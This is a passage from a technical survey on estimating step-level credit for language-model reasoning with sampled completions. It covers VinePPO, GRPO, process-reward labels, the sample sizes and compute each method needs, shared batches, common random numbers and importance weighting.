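Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, consider VinePPO to require too much compute to be practical for modern long reasoning. Their method cuts each solution once, 90 per cent of the way through the reasoning, and samples eight continuations. The average score of the continuations replaces the original outcome reward for the whole solution. The method does not compute step credits, but they use it to test whether a less noisy reward improves training on long solutions.

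They found that the outcome was often still uncertain near the end of a solution. For short, correct solutions to hard problems, continuations from the 90 per cent mark succeeded on average as little as 74 per cent of the time. At that success rate, the variance of a single score is still about three quarters of its maximum. Long solutions may therefore leave more late prefixes undecided than the VinePPO experiments suggest.

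On three years of the AIME, a mathematics competition, a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model averaged 90.8 per cent accuracy with GRPO and 93.8 per cent with the new method. Extra solutions alone did not produce the gain, since GRPO with 128 solutions per problem instead of 16 reached only 90.6 per cent. With 2, 4, 8 and 16 continuations, the new method averaged 92.9, 92.8, 93.8 and 93.2 per cent. Two continuations gave most of the improvement, and the later differences are too irregular to identify a best number. For a Qwen model of similar size, the gain over GRPO was about one percentage point.

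Other recent methods are meant to improve the critic instead. *TPPO* (2026) changes how the critic learns, so that training needs no additional completions. *SPPO* (2026) treats the whole answer as a single decision and so avoids step credits.

### Absolute values, selection and thresholds

Someone looking for influential steps, helpful or harmful, may rank them by the absolute size of their credit. Errors of −0.25 and +0.25 then both count as 0.25 instead of cancelling. With V = 0.5 and K = 8, a step with no effect has an average absolute credit of 0.196, almost indistinguishable from the 0.211 for a step that raises the rate from 0.5 to 0.6. The average of the absolute values over repeated estimates converges to 0.196, not zero. Only a larger K helps, and with 32 completions the step with no effect still averages about 0.10.

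Discarding negative credits has a similar effect. The idle step then averages +0.098, about the same as the true credit of the useful step.

Selecting the step with the highest estimated credit creates a larger error, because that step's estimate is likely to have a large positive error. If all steps are idle at V = 0.5 and K = 8, the largest estimated credit averages 0.38 among ten steps and 0.55 among fifty. These figures treat the credits as independent. Neighbouring credits in one solution share an estimate, but this makes little difference to the maximum.

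Suppose that one of the ten steps raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.6. With ties broken at random, that step gets the highest estimated credit only 17 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a blind guess. Fresh completions would give an unbiased estimate of the top-ranked step's credit, but would not correct a wrong choice of step.

The same problem can affect the evaluation of a training method. For each run, Qian and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest combined AIME score. This selection probably raises every method's reported accuracy somewhat, and more so for methods whose scores vary more between checkpoints.

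A threshold turns noise into a fixed rate of wrong labels. With the earlier threshold of 0.1, the idle step passes 40 per cent of the time and the useful step 56 per cent. A process reward model trained on a very large number of these labels would learn scores of 0.40 and 0.56. More training examples would make these scores more precise but would not bring them closer to the correct labels, 0 and 1.

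### Dividing by an estimated spread

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes how much weight each problem receives. If p̂ is the fraction of correct solutions in the group, *SPPO* gives the credits as √((1 − p̂)/p̂) for a correct solution and −√(p̂/(1 − p̂)) for a wrong one. With four of eight correct, the credits are +1 and −1, a gap of 2. With one of eight correct, they are +2.65 and −0.38, a gap of 3.02. Without the division, the gap would be 1 in both cases. Larger groups make p̂ more accurate but do not remove the extra weight on very easy and very hard problems.

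The division does more damage when the success rates being compared come from partway through different solutions. Near the beginning, eight solutions to one problem may all have a success rate close to 0.5, so the differences between their estimates are nearly all noise. With K = 8, the estimates typically spread by about 0.18, and dividing by that spread turns the noise into credits of around +1 and −1. Near the end, four solutions might have a rate of 1 and four a rate of 0. Their credits are also +1 and −1, but these reflect a real difference. If the early success rates are exactly equal, even a thousand completions per prefix would not help, because the division would enlarge the smaller noise to the same size.

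Teng, Bai and colleagues (2026) observed this failure in *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage*. They estimated success rates with K = 8, converted them into group-relative credits, and found that the credits for early tokens often had the wrong sign. Training on these credits did consistently worse than GRPO with outcome reward alone. A rough calculation shows why the signs were often wrong. If one early prefix is truly 0.05 better than the average of seven others near V = 0.5, its estimated credit has the wrong sign about 40 per cent of the time.

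This calculation differs from VinePPO's, which subtracts the success rate of the same solution one step earlier. *Back to the Definition* (2026) explains the difference for multi-step agent tasks. After the first step, the solutions in a group no longer share a prefix, so their average is not a valid baseline for the next step. Sampling several next steps from one prefix restores a fair comparison. Teng and colleagues' result is therefore strong evidence against group-relative credits from few completions, but it does not show that raw differences fail.

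Cutting the reasoning early creates a similar problem in the method of Qian and colleagues. When they kept 25 per cent of the reasoning or less, training made the model worse. With 0 per cent kept, all solutions to a problem would have the same expected reward, so their ranking would be pure noise. The reward would also be unrelated to the reasoning after the cut, although training still applies it there.

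Teng and colleagues also cut early, between one sixth and one half of the average solution length, but their training improved. They use the continuation scores to train only the part before the cut, and compare those scores with a baseline from earlier training. An early cut is evidently not harmful in itself, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to isolate the reason for the different results.

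### Labels that require only one success

"Hard" labels for process reward models, which require only one success among K completions, are more non-linear still. All K completions fail with probability (1 − V)^K, so

probability of the label "correct" = 1 − (1 − V)^K

| True success rate V | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.10 | 57% | 81% | more than 99% |
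| 0.20 | 83% | 97% | more than 99% |

As K grows, the label increasingly shows only whether success is possible at all, rather than how likely it is. A larger K helps with a sound step on a hard problem, where the completer rarely succeeds and a few completions could easily all fail, but it increases the error for a mistake that the completer occasionally repairs. If the completer recovers 10 per cent of the time, the mistake is more likely to be labelled correct with 16 completions than with 8.

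The errors accumulate when the labels are used to locate the first mistake in a solution. Suppose a correct solution has ten intermediate steps, each with a success rate of 0.3. With eight completions per step, 45 per cent of such solutions will have at least one step where every completion fails, so that the step is wrongly labelled "incorrect". With 16 completions per step, this falls to 3 per cent.

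*SCAN* measured the combined error on ProcessBench, whose 3,400 solutions have human labels for the first mistake. With eight completions per step, 56.2 per cent of the labels were wrong when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the completions, and 51.8 per cent when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote them. Some labels placed the mistake too early, mainly on questions the completer rarely solved. Others placed it too late or missed it, because the completer corrected the mistake and reached the right answer.

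*SCAN* attributes these errors mainly to the limits of the completing model, but it kept the number of completions at eight and so did not measure how much the small K contributed. Some of the errors clearly have a cause other than small K. Labels come too late when completions successfully repair a mistake, and more completions could only make late labels more common. A small K is also unlikely to cause early labels where the success rate is high, because at V = 0.75 all eight completions fail only about once in 65,000 attempts.

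False labels on early steps of hard questions could come from either sampling noise or systematic error. If the completer can never finish from a sound prefix, extra completions won't correct the label. If it succeeds 5 per cent of the time, using 64 completions instead of eight would prevent most of the false labels.

*SCAN*'s correction does not separate the two causes either, because favouring questions that the completer often solves removes both cases where the completer is too weak and cases where eight completions are too few. The correction reduced the share of wrong labels to 19.1 per cent for Llama and 29.4 per cent for Qwen. Labelling the same solutions with the same completer at K = 8 and K = 64 would show how many of the early labels disappear with more sampling.

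## How many completions does reliable credit need, and what does labelling every step cost?

The number of completions needed to measure a credit depends on the size of the credit, the success rates on either side of it, and the acceptable error rate. The compute needed to sample them depends mainly on the number of steps. Measuring small credits in long solutions therefore takes many completions and a lot of compute.

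### Sample size for a single credit

Let d be the true credit of a step. The variance formula for a difference gives the K at which d equals two standard errors:

K = 4 · [ V_(t−1)(1 − V_(t−1)) + V_t(1 − V_t) ] / d²

For step 2 of the five-step example, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49 and d is 0.10, so K = 4 × 0.49/0.01 = 196. For step 4, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33 and d is 0.30, so K is about 15.

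Even with 196 completions, a test would often miss the effect of step 2. Suppose the test counts a step as having an effect if its estimated credit is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. An idle step then passes 5 per cent of the time, which is the test's significance level. With K = 196, the true credit of step 2 is almost exactly at the threshold, so the estimate falls short of it about half of the time. The test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real effect, is therefore only about 50 per cent for step 2.

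For 80 per cent power, the true credit must lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because a normally distributed error is above −0.84 standard errors 80 per cent of the time. The factor of 4 in the formula then becomes (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.85.

| Step | True credit | K for two standard errors | K for 80% power at the 5% level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | +0.10 | 196 | 385 |
| 4 | +0.30 | 15 | 29 |
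| 5 | +0.10 | 36 | 71 |

These figures rely on the normal approximation. A common variant, which sets the threshold using the average of the two success rates, gives 388 for step 2 and 32 for step 4.

The figure of 71 for step 5 is higher than necessary if the aim is only to show that the step had some effect. The success rate after the step is exactly 1, so a single failed completion sampled from before it proves that the rate rose. Sixteen such completions include at least one failure 81 per cent of the time.

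For a given credit, the noise is greatest when the two success rates lie equally far above and below 0.5. Then K = 2/d² − 2 for two standard errors, and K = 3.92/d² − 3.92 for 80 per cent power. A credit half as large therefore needs about four times as many completions. A credit of 0.05 needs about 800 for two standard errors and 1,570 for 80 per cent power. A credit of 0.01, the average in the earlier fifty-step solution, needs about 20,000 and 39,000 respectively.

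### Testing many steps at once

At the 5 per cent level, a solution with 100 idle steps would produce about five false detections. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of steps, which keeps the chance of any false detection below 5 per cent. With 100 steps, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.48 standard errors. Detecting a credit like step 2's with 80 per cent power then takes about 915 completions per prefix instead of 385. With five steps, the corrected test takes about 570.

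Longer solutions also tend to have smaller credits, with an average square of V_0(1 − V_0)/n. The noise can be averaged in the same way. If uncertainty about the answer falls evenly from the first step to the last, the average of V_t(1 − V_t) is V_0(1 − V_0)(1 − t/n). Adding the terms for the two ends of each step and averaging over all n steps gives an average noise variance of V_0(1 − V_0)/K. Therefore

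average squared credit / average noise variance = K/n

With eight completions per prefix and 100 steps, the noise variance is 12.5 times the average squared credit. For a credit of typical size to equal two standard errors, the number of completions per prefix, K, must be four times the number of steps, n. That is 20 completions per prefix for five steps and 400 for 100 steps. The noise is worse if the answer stays undecided until late in the solution. Real credits are uneven, so a few decisive steps need fewer than 4n completions and the many small ones need more.

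### The cost in sampled tokens

Suppose that all n steps have the same length, and that a completion is as long as the part of the original solution it replaces. A completion from the bare problem then costs one full solution, and a completion after step t costs (n − t)/n of one. The finished solution needs no completions. With K completions from each unfinished prefix, the total is

K · [ n + (n − 1) + … + 1 ] / n = K(n + 1)/2 full solutions

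| Steps n | Completions K | Cost in full solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 200 | 600 |
| 100 | 8 | 404 |
| 100 | 200 | 10,100 |

*Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain* (Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar formula that comes to K(n − 1)/2 full solutions, or 16 instead of 24 for the running example with K = 8. The total is lower because it omits the K completions from the bare problem. The credit of step 1 requires those completions, but a label that records only the level V̂_t does not. Different solutions to the same problem can share them, so fewer are needed per solution when the same problem has many labelled solutions.

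If each of the n steps has s tokens, sampling K completions from every prefix takes K · s · n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps in a trace (a written-out chain of reasoning) roughly quadruples this total, because it doubles both the number of prefixes and the average distance from a prefix to the answer. With 30 tokens per step and K = 200, a 100-step trace needs about 30 million sampled tokens and a 200-step trace about 121 million. Splitting the longer trace into 100 steps of 60 tokens would reduce its total to about 61 million, but each credit would cover twice as much text.

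K is fixed in these figures. If K also rises to 4n to compensate for the shrinking credits, labelling every step requires 2n(n + 1) full solutions, or 20,200 for 100 steps. The number of tokens then grows with the cube of the trace length.

### What the token count leaves out

The model must process a prefix before continuing from it. If it does so separately for every completion, each completion and its prefix together amount to one full solution, so the model processes K · n full solutions. In the running example with K = 8, this is equivalent to 40 full solutions, 24 of newly sampled text and 16 of prefix text. *Athena* (2025), which trains process reward models on text and images, gives the same factor for the computation needed to label steps relative to labelling only the final answer. *AutoPSV* (2024) also counts both input and output tokens when it compares labelling methods.

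Prefix caching removes most of the repeated reading. The software stores the model's internal state for text it has already read, so all K completions can start from the same stored state. Each prefix also extends the previous one, so the model needs to read the original solution only once. In the running example, reading falls from the equivalent of 16 full solutions to less than one. Royer and colleagues assume this kind of caching in their cost formula.

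Even with caching, sampling a token late in a long trace takes more computation than sampling an early one, because a standard language model compares each new token with all the text before it. With fixed step length and fixed K, the total computation for these comparisons grows with the cube of the trace length.

Token counts alone are a poor guide to running time, because completions from different prefixes do not depend on one another and a graphics processor can generate many of them together. *SCAN* reports that, with the same labelling method, batching queries across processors was more than twice as fast as sending them to separate model servers. At K = 9, an eight-step solution needs completions totalling about 40 full solutions in length, yet VinePPO's training steps took only about two to five times as long as PPO's.

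Each of the K · n completions also needs an answer check, so a 100-step trace with K = 200 needs 20,000 checks. Royer and colleagues check maths answers with a program that tests mathematical equivalence, Python code with unit tests, and database queries by executing them and comparing the results. If one set of unit tests takes a second, 20,000 checks take more than five and a half hours of processor time for a single trace.

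Tool calls can cost more than generating the text. If every step makes one call, the completions for that 100-step trace require 200 × 100 × 101/2, or about a million, calls. If the environment cannot save and restore its state, each completion must also repeat the calls in its prefix, which raises the total to two million.

### Labelling once or at every iteration

Developers need to label a process reward model's dataset only once, so they can spread the compute over every later use of the trained model. They can also run the completions whenever processors are free.

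Reinforcement learning with the policy's own credits requires repeated labelling, because every update changes the policy's success rates and new solutions need their own completions. If each training iteration uses 500 five-step solutions, labelling them takes as much generation as 12,000 full solutions at K = 8 and 300,000 at K = 200. Over a hundred iterations, the totals are 1.2 million and 30 million.

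Training rarely needs 200 completions per prefix, because noise in the raw differences averages out over many solutions. The sample sizes above apply to conclusions about a single step, such as whether it caused a failure. They also give a rough idea of how unreliable each label is when a training method applies a threshold to it.

### Process-reward datasets

Most Monte Carlo datasets for process reward models use eight completions per step. *Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a 7-billion-parameter completer to label about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to competition problems. The paper lists the computation needed for completions as a limitation but reports no total. If the solutions average eight steps, the formula gives the equivalent of 28 full solutions per labelled solution, or about 12 million altogether, excluding completions from the bare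 problem.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, also used eight completions per estimate for OmegaPRM. Their training set had 1.5 million step labels for 12,000 competition problems. Their method uses binary search to test fewer prefixes. With the same computing budget, it produced 15 million labels, while labelling every step produced 200,000. That is 75 times as many labels, but each estimate is still as noisy as any other from eight completions. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) also uses eight completions.

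*SCAN* reports computing time directly. Its first dataset, of 101,000 samples, took 174.4 GPU hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, or about 6 GPU seconds per sample. Adding samples from two larger models brought the total to 197,000 samples and 374.5 GPU hours, or 47 hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

*SCAN* uses this little compute partly because it does not label every step. It estimates success rates only for steps in wrong solutions, and stops at the first prefix from which all eight completions fail. If the model usually solves a problem, *SCAN* accepts its correct solutions without checking the steps, because checking a ten-step solution would take 80 completions. Raising K from 8 to 200 would multiply the GPU hours for the first dataset by about 25, to roughly 4,400, if completions account for nearly all of them. The true increase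 could be larger, because an occasional success among 200 completions would make *SCAN* check more steps before stopping.

| Study | Completions per prefix | What it labelled | Credit equal to two standard errors | Credit detected with 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shao and colleagues | 8 | about 440,000 solutions | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Luo and colleagues | 8 | 1.5 million steps | 0.45 | 0.57 |
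| Zhang and colleagues | 8 | 3 to 4 million solutions | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| *SCAN* | 8 | 197,000 samples, not all step by step | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | 9 | new solutions at every iteration | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Bogdan and colleagues | 100 | 20 long traces | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The last two columns are for the noisiest case, with success rates on either side of 0.5, and the normal approximation is rough at K = 8. Even so, eight completions can reliably detect only a step that nearly decides the outcome. Most of the process-reward datasets had a less demanding purpose, because their labels do not record changes in the success rate.

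Shao and colleagues tested the less demanding kind of label, which requires only one success, on 160 steps from grade-school problems that they had labelled by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and K = 4, these labels were 86 per cent accurate, with a sampling margin of about five percentage points either way. Accuracy then fell as K rose, which they attribute to false positives, while the fraction of successes moved closer to the human labels. Four completions may therefore be enough to tell a usable prefix from a hopeless one on easy problems, but this result does little to show whether they can measure a change of 0.10 in success rate.

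### Sentence-resampling studies

Researchers who want to know which sentences matter in a particular trace need much more precise estimates. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 completions from the start of each sentence in 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten competition problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Success rates in this range leave room for a sentence to raise or lower them, but sampling noise is also high there.

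The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. By the formula, sampling 100 completions per prefix for a trace of average length takes the equivalent of about 7,260 full solutions, or 31 million tokens. Twenty such traces would take about 610 million tokens, and the real total would be higher because the longest traces add more than the short ones save. Counted in full solutions, the sampling for one trace would be enough to label about 200 eight-step solutions of the same length at K = 8.

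Bogdan and colleagues mainly measure a sentence's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of final answers with and without it, rather than by the difference in success rates. This divergence is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise, so sampling noise can only push the estimate upwards for a sentence that has no effect. With two possible answers, each near 50 per cent, and 100 completions each with and without the sentence, the estimate for such a sentence averages about 0.01. For a sentence that moves the success rate from 0.5 to 0.6, the true divergence is 0.02 and the estimate averages about 0.03. The noise adds more when there are more possible answers.

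They also discard completions whose replacement sentence is too similar in meaning to the original, since these show little about what happens without it. If half of the 100 pass this filter, the credit needed to reach two standard errors rises from about 0.14 to 0.17. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that keeps only completions in which the sentence's meaning never reappears later in the trace. If only ten of 100 qualified, the credit needed would be about 0.33. The required K must therefore count only the completions left after filtering.

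Bogdan and colleagues mainly found that sentences that make a plan or express uncertainty, including those that turn back from an earlier idea, had a larger average effect than sentences that recall facts or calculate. An average over many sentences has much less random error than the score of any one sentence, so 100 completions can be enough for this comparison even where they are too few to rank individual sentences. But averaging does not remove the upward bias caused by noise, which could inflate the average more for types that tend to occur while many answers are still possible.

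The number of tokens this procedure samples grows roughly with the square of the trace's length. At the same average sentence length, a 30,000-token trace has about 1,030 sentences. With 100 completions per prefix, it would need about 1.5 billion sampled tokens, roughly 50 times as many as the average trace in *Thought Anchors*, although it is only seven times as long. Detecting a credit of 0.10 with 80 per cent power would take nearly four times that 1.5 billion.

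## What is gained by reusing completions across neighbouring steps?

The success rate after one step is also the success rate before the next, so the same batch of completions can be used to calculate both steps' credits. The compute totals so far already assume this sharing. Without it, each of the n differences would need two batches, except the last, which would need one because the solution already has a final answer. That makes 2n − 1 batches instead of n. For the five-step example with K = 8, sharing reduces the number of completions from 72 to 40, and their total length from the equivalent of 40 full solutions to 24.

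### Why neighbouring errors have opposite signs

As in the earlier example of an overestimate, the error e_t in V̂_t enters the credit of step t with a plus sign and the credit of step t + 1 with a minus sign. The batches are independent, so only this shared error contributes to the covariance:

covariance of the credits of steps t and t + 1 = −variance of V̂_t = −V_t(1 − V_t)/K

If the three success rates are about equal, each credit has about twice the variance of V̂_t, so the correlation between the errors of neighbouring credits is about −1/2. Raising K makes both errors smaller but doesn't change their correlation. In the five-step example, the correlations lie between about −0.5 and −0.6. Credits further apart share no batch, so their errors are independent.

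The same example shows the effect of one lucky batch. Suppose four of eight completions succeed before step 1, five after step 2, five after step 3 and seven after step 4. The table compares an ordinary batch after step 1 with a lucky one.

| Step | True credit | Estimate if 4 of 8 succeed after step 1 | Estimate if 6 of 8 succeed after step 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 2 | +0.10 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
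| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.30 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 5 | +0.10 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| Total | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |

Two extra successes among the eight completions make the idle first step look helpful and the useful second step look harmful. When the true success rate is 0.50, six or more of the eight succeed 14 per cent of the time.

In a run of idle steps at V = 0.5, a step with an estimated credit of +0.25 is followed, on average, by one with −0.125. A reader could easily mistake this effect of a lucky batch for a good idea that the model then spoiled. An unlucky batch gives the reverse pattern, which looks like a mistake followed by a correction. Sampling a fresh batch from the prefix between the two steps helps check whether either pattern is real.

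### What cancels in the total

The estimated credits add up in the same way as the true ones, so the errors in the intermediate estimates cancel:

(V̂_1 − V̂_0) + (V̂_2 − V̂_1) + … + (V_n − V̂_(n−1)) = V_n − V̂_0

Reusing completions across neighbouring steps lets errors cancel when the step credits are added up. In the five-step example with K = 8, the total credit has a standard error of 0.18, which is less than the 0.25 for step 1 alone. With separate batches, the errors would not cancel, and the standard error of the total would be 0.49. The individual credits are equally noisy with or without reuse.

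Any run of consecutive steps has the same property, because its total credit depends only on the estimates at its two ends. For example, steps 1 and 2 together get +0.125 in both columns of the table. We may therefore be able to tell that a pair of steps helped without knowing which of them did. This idea is related to smoothing.

The negative correlation does not add noise to the raw policy gradient. With a shared batch, the update multiplies the error e_t by g_t − g_(t+1), where g_t is again the direction that makes step t more likely. With separate batches, two independent errors multiply g_t and g_(t+1). The noise has the same average squared size in both cases, because g_(t+1) averages to zero over the policy's possible next steps, whatever step t was.

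### Shared and separate batches at equal cost

Forty-five completions can provide five shared batches of nine or nine separate batches of five. The two arrangements use about the same number of tokens, equivalent to 27 and 25 full solutions respectively.

| Step | Standard error, separate batches of 5 | Standard error, shared batches of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
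| 3 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Sharing completions between neighbouring steps reduces every standard error by 25 per cent. In a long solution the reduction approaches 29 per cent, because each batch can be almost twice as large.

Sharing batches helps least when two neighbouring credits are compared with each other, because the error e_t then counts twice. With success rates near 0.5, sharing still lowers the standard error of the difference between the two credits from 0.45 to 0.41.

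The original solution is itself a completion of each of its prefixes, so its final score could be added to every batch. This would not improve the signal-to-noise ratio. The same score enters the estimates before and after a step and cancels in the difference, while the divisor rises from K to K + 1, which multiplies every credit by K/(K + 1).

### Making the two estimates vary together

Another kind of reuse applies to the random numbers behind the completions. For any two estimates X and Y,

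variance of (X − Y) = variance of X + variance of Y − 2 · covariance of X and Y

Estimates from independent completions have zero covariance. If chance errors tend to raise or lower both estimates together, the covariance is positive and part of the error cancels in their difference. When the two estimates have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is (1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent completions.

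In simulation research, the standard way to produce such a correlation is to run both alternatives with the same random draws, a technique called common random numbers. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) traces the technique to 1953 and notes that the "vine" version of TRPO, a 2015 reinforcement learning algorithm, used it to compare actions. VinePPO also restarts from intermediate states, but its completions are independent.

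The benefit can be very large when the random draws stay aligned. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) reports that, across 32 saved moments in a fire simulator, the variance of the credit was 934 times as large when the two runs behind each credit used independent fire draws as when they shared them. Sharing draws would increase the variance if the covariance between the two runs were negative, and *Sparse mean localization by information theory* (2017) notes that common random numbers do not always reduce the variance.

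The gain is limited when completions are scored only as correct or incorrect. It is largest when the completion after a step succeeds whenever its partner before the step does. If the step raises the success rate by d, the two scores then differ with probability d, and the completion after the step is always the one that succeeds. The variance for one pair is therefore d − d². For step 2 this is 0.09, compared with 0.49 for independent completions, so the K at which the credit equals two standard errors falls from 196 to 36. For a credit of 0.01, it falls from about 20,000 to 396.

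### How two continuations can share their luck

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler picks one. The Gumbel-max method adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest sum. It still chooses each token with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. If two continuations use the same random numbers and have the same next-token probabilities, the method picks the same token for both.

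Two continuations usually choose the same token even when their token probabilities differ slightly. Let ε be the total variation distance between their two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in token probability. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) gives the chance of a different choice as at least ε and at most 2ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the continuations disagree at a given token between 1 and 2 per cent of the time.

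Small disagreement rates build up over a long text. If the distributions differ by ε at every token until the continuations diverge, these bounds give the following chances that the two texts are still identical.

| Difference ε | After 100 tokens | After 500 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 82 to 90% | 37 to 61% |
| 0.01 | 14 to 37% | less than 1% |

After the first token where two continuations differ, each conditions on different text, so the same random numbers may pick unrelated words. The continuations can still reach the same answer, and their scores may still be correlated, but the shared random numbers contribute less and less to that correlation.

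Sharing random numbers between completions raises an additional alignment problem for step credits. A completion sampled from before step 2 must generate its own version of that step, while one sampled from after step 2 begins with step 3. If both use the same list of random numbers from the start, the numbers that choose the words of step 2 in one completion choose the words of step 3 in the other. This misalignment occurs even if the step contributes nothing to the solution.

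Indexing the random numbers by reasoning step instead of by token position would help, provided both completions divide the argument similarly. *A finite difference method for estimating second order parameter sensitivities* (2012) supports the general idea. It found that, in simulated chemical reactions, a coupling that often brought diverging paths back together gave lower variance than sharing random numbers alone.

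### Experiments with language models

The experiment closest to step credit is in *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026). Its method, TWICE, credits the turns of a search agent, a language model that sends queries to a search tool and then answers a question. TWICE replaces one turn with an alternative sampled from the same policy, reuses the random numbers of all later turns, and subtracts the alternative's score from the original's. Each random number belongs to a particular turn, line and position, so a longer query does not shift the numbers for later turns.

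Surio and colleagues compared the credits for 1,036 decisions by a 3-billion-parameter model with reference values from 128 completions each. Among decisions with a reference credit of at least 0.05 in either direction, TWICE's credits had the wrong sign 6.9 per cent of the time, compared with 21.7 per cent for an earlier method with independent random numbers and 18.6 per cent for VinePPO with two completions per prefix. The reference values are also noisy. A success rate from 128 completions has a standard error of up to 0.044, so some of the reference signs near the cut-off are probably unreliable.

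The average correlation between the paired scores was 0.57, so one coupled pair was as informative as about 2.3 independent pairs. The correlation was 0.72 for decisions with a credit below 0.05 and 0.21 for those above 0.4. Coupling therefore helped most with small credits, where independent sampling is least informative. When a single seed controlled the whole episode, the first change in length misaligned the random numbers, and the average correlation fell to 0.29.

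Training also improved with coupled alternatives. Average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks was 42.7 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent for independent alternatives at a matched budget. However, the episodes were short, with at most eight search calls, and Surio and colleagues expect a lower correlation in long continuations and at high sampling temperatures (which make the choice of tokens more random).

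Other experiments compare whole models instead of steps. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of models the same random numbers and measured the difference in their accuracy. This coupling reduced the samples needed for a given error by 40 per cent for two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions, and by up to 75 per cent for very similar models. It gave no reduction for very different models, because their scores were almost uncorrelated.

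The results for the Qwen family fit the expectation that coupling weakens in longer texts. Coupling saved at least 10 per cent of the samples for about 61 per cent of model pairs on grade-school mathematics, but for only 32 per cent on programming problems. The mathematics prompt specified a single number with no reasoning, while the programs were longer. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so length may not be the reason.

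*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from comparing slightly altered copies of one model that generate new answers to grade-school problems. Shared seeds reduced the variance of the difference between copies only for the smallest alterations, where it fell to 0.82 of the level at which sharing seeds gives no benefit.

None of these experiments measures the credit of a step in a written mathematical solution. Surio and colleagues believe they are the first to use shared sampling noise for credit assignment in language-model training. The correlation across hundreds or thousands of tokens of mathematics is unknown, but the divergence bounds suggest it may be low.

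Lower variance in comparisons does not guarantee a less noisy update. Sakib constructs a two-action example in which all attempts in a group share the same grading errors. The variance of the reward differences falls by 9 per cent, but the variance of the gradient more than doubles. Coupling the completions used to credit a step is a different arrangement, in which each solution can have its own set of random numbers. Reusing one set for every solution would be a mistake, because the same errors could then recur across the batch instead of averaging out.

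### Completions from earlier training iterations

Training software could also store completions and reuse them after the policy has changed, but this is of limited use for step credits. A stored completion only helps estimate the success rate of the prefix it started from. Most prefixes in new solutions are new, and the only one certain to recur is the problem with no steps after it.

Replaying the old solutions along with their completions avoids this difficulty. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) replays solutions, though not step-level completions. Its method generates new solutions for part of each batch and fills the rest from a store of recent ones.

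The stored completions come from the old policy, so their plain average estimates the old success rate. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each completion's score by p/q, where p is the probability that the current policy generates the completion and q is the probability that the old policy did. The weighted scores then average to the current success rate, provided that the old policy could have generated every completion the current one can.

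The weights add variance of their own. If they are unrelated to whether the answer is correct, and m is the average squared weight, then

variance of the weighted estimate = (V · m − V²) / K

If the policy has not changed, m = 1 and the formula reduces to V(1 − V)/K. Otherwise, m exceeds 1. A completion's weight is the product of its token ratios, so small changes compound. Suppose the token ratios vary independently around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then m = 1.0025^L for a completion of L tokens, which gives the following values at V = 0.5.

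| Tokens in a completion | Average squared weight m | Fresh completions with the same variance as 8 old ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| 500 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 12.1 | 0.3 |

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by K reduces the variance but adds a small bias. Eight reused completions of 500 tokens then have an effective sample size of about 2.3, meaning they are about as informative as 2.3 fresh ones. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) warns that when the effective sample size collapses, gradient estimates can become unstable and reward can also collapse.

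Leaving out the weights removes this variance but introduces bias. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) shows that, for policy gradients, the bias is zero if the policy has not changed and grows with the mismatch between the old and new policies. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) treats a mild bias of this kind as preferable to the variance, in a method that trains a model on the answers it gives after feedback.

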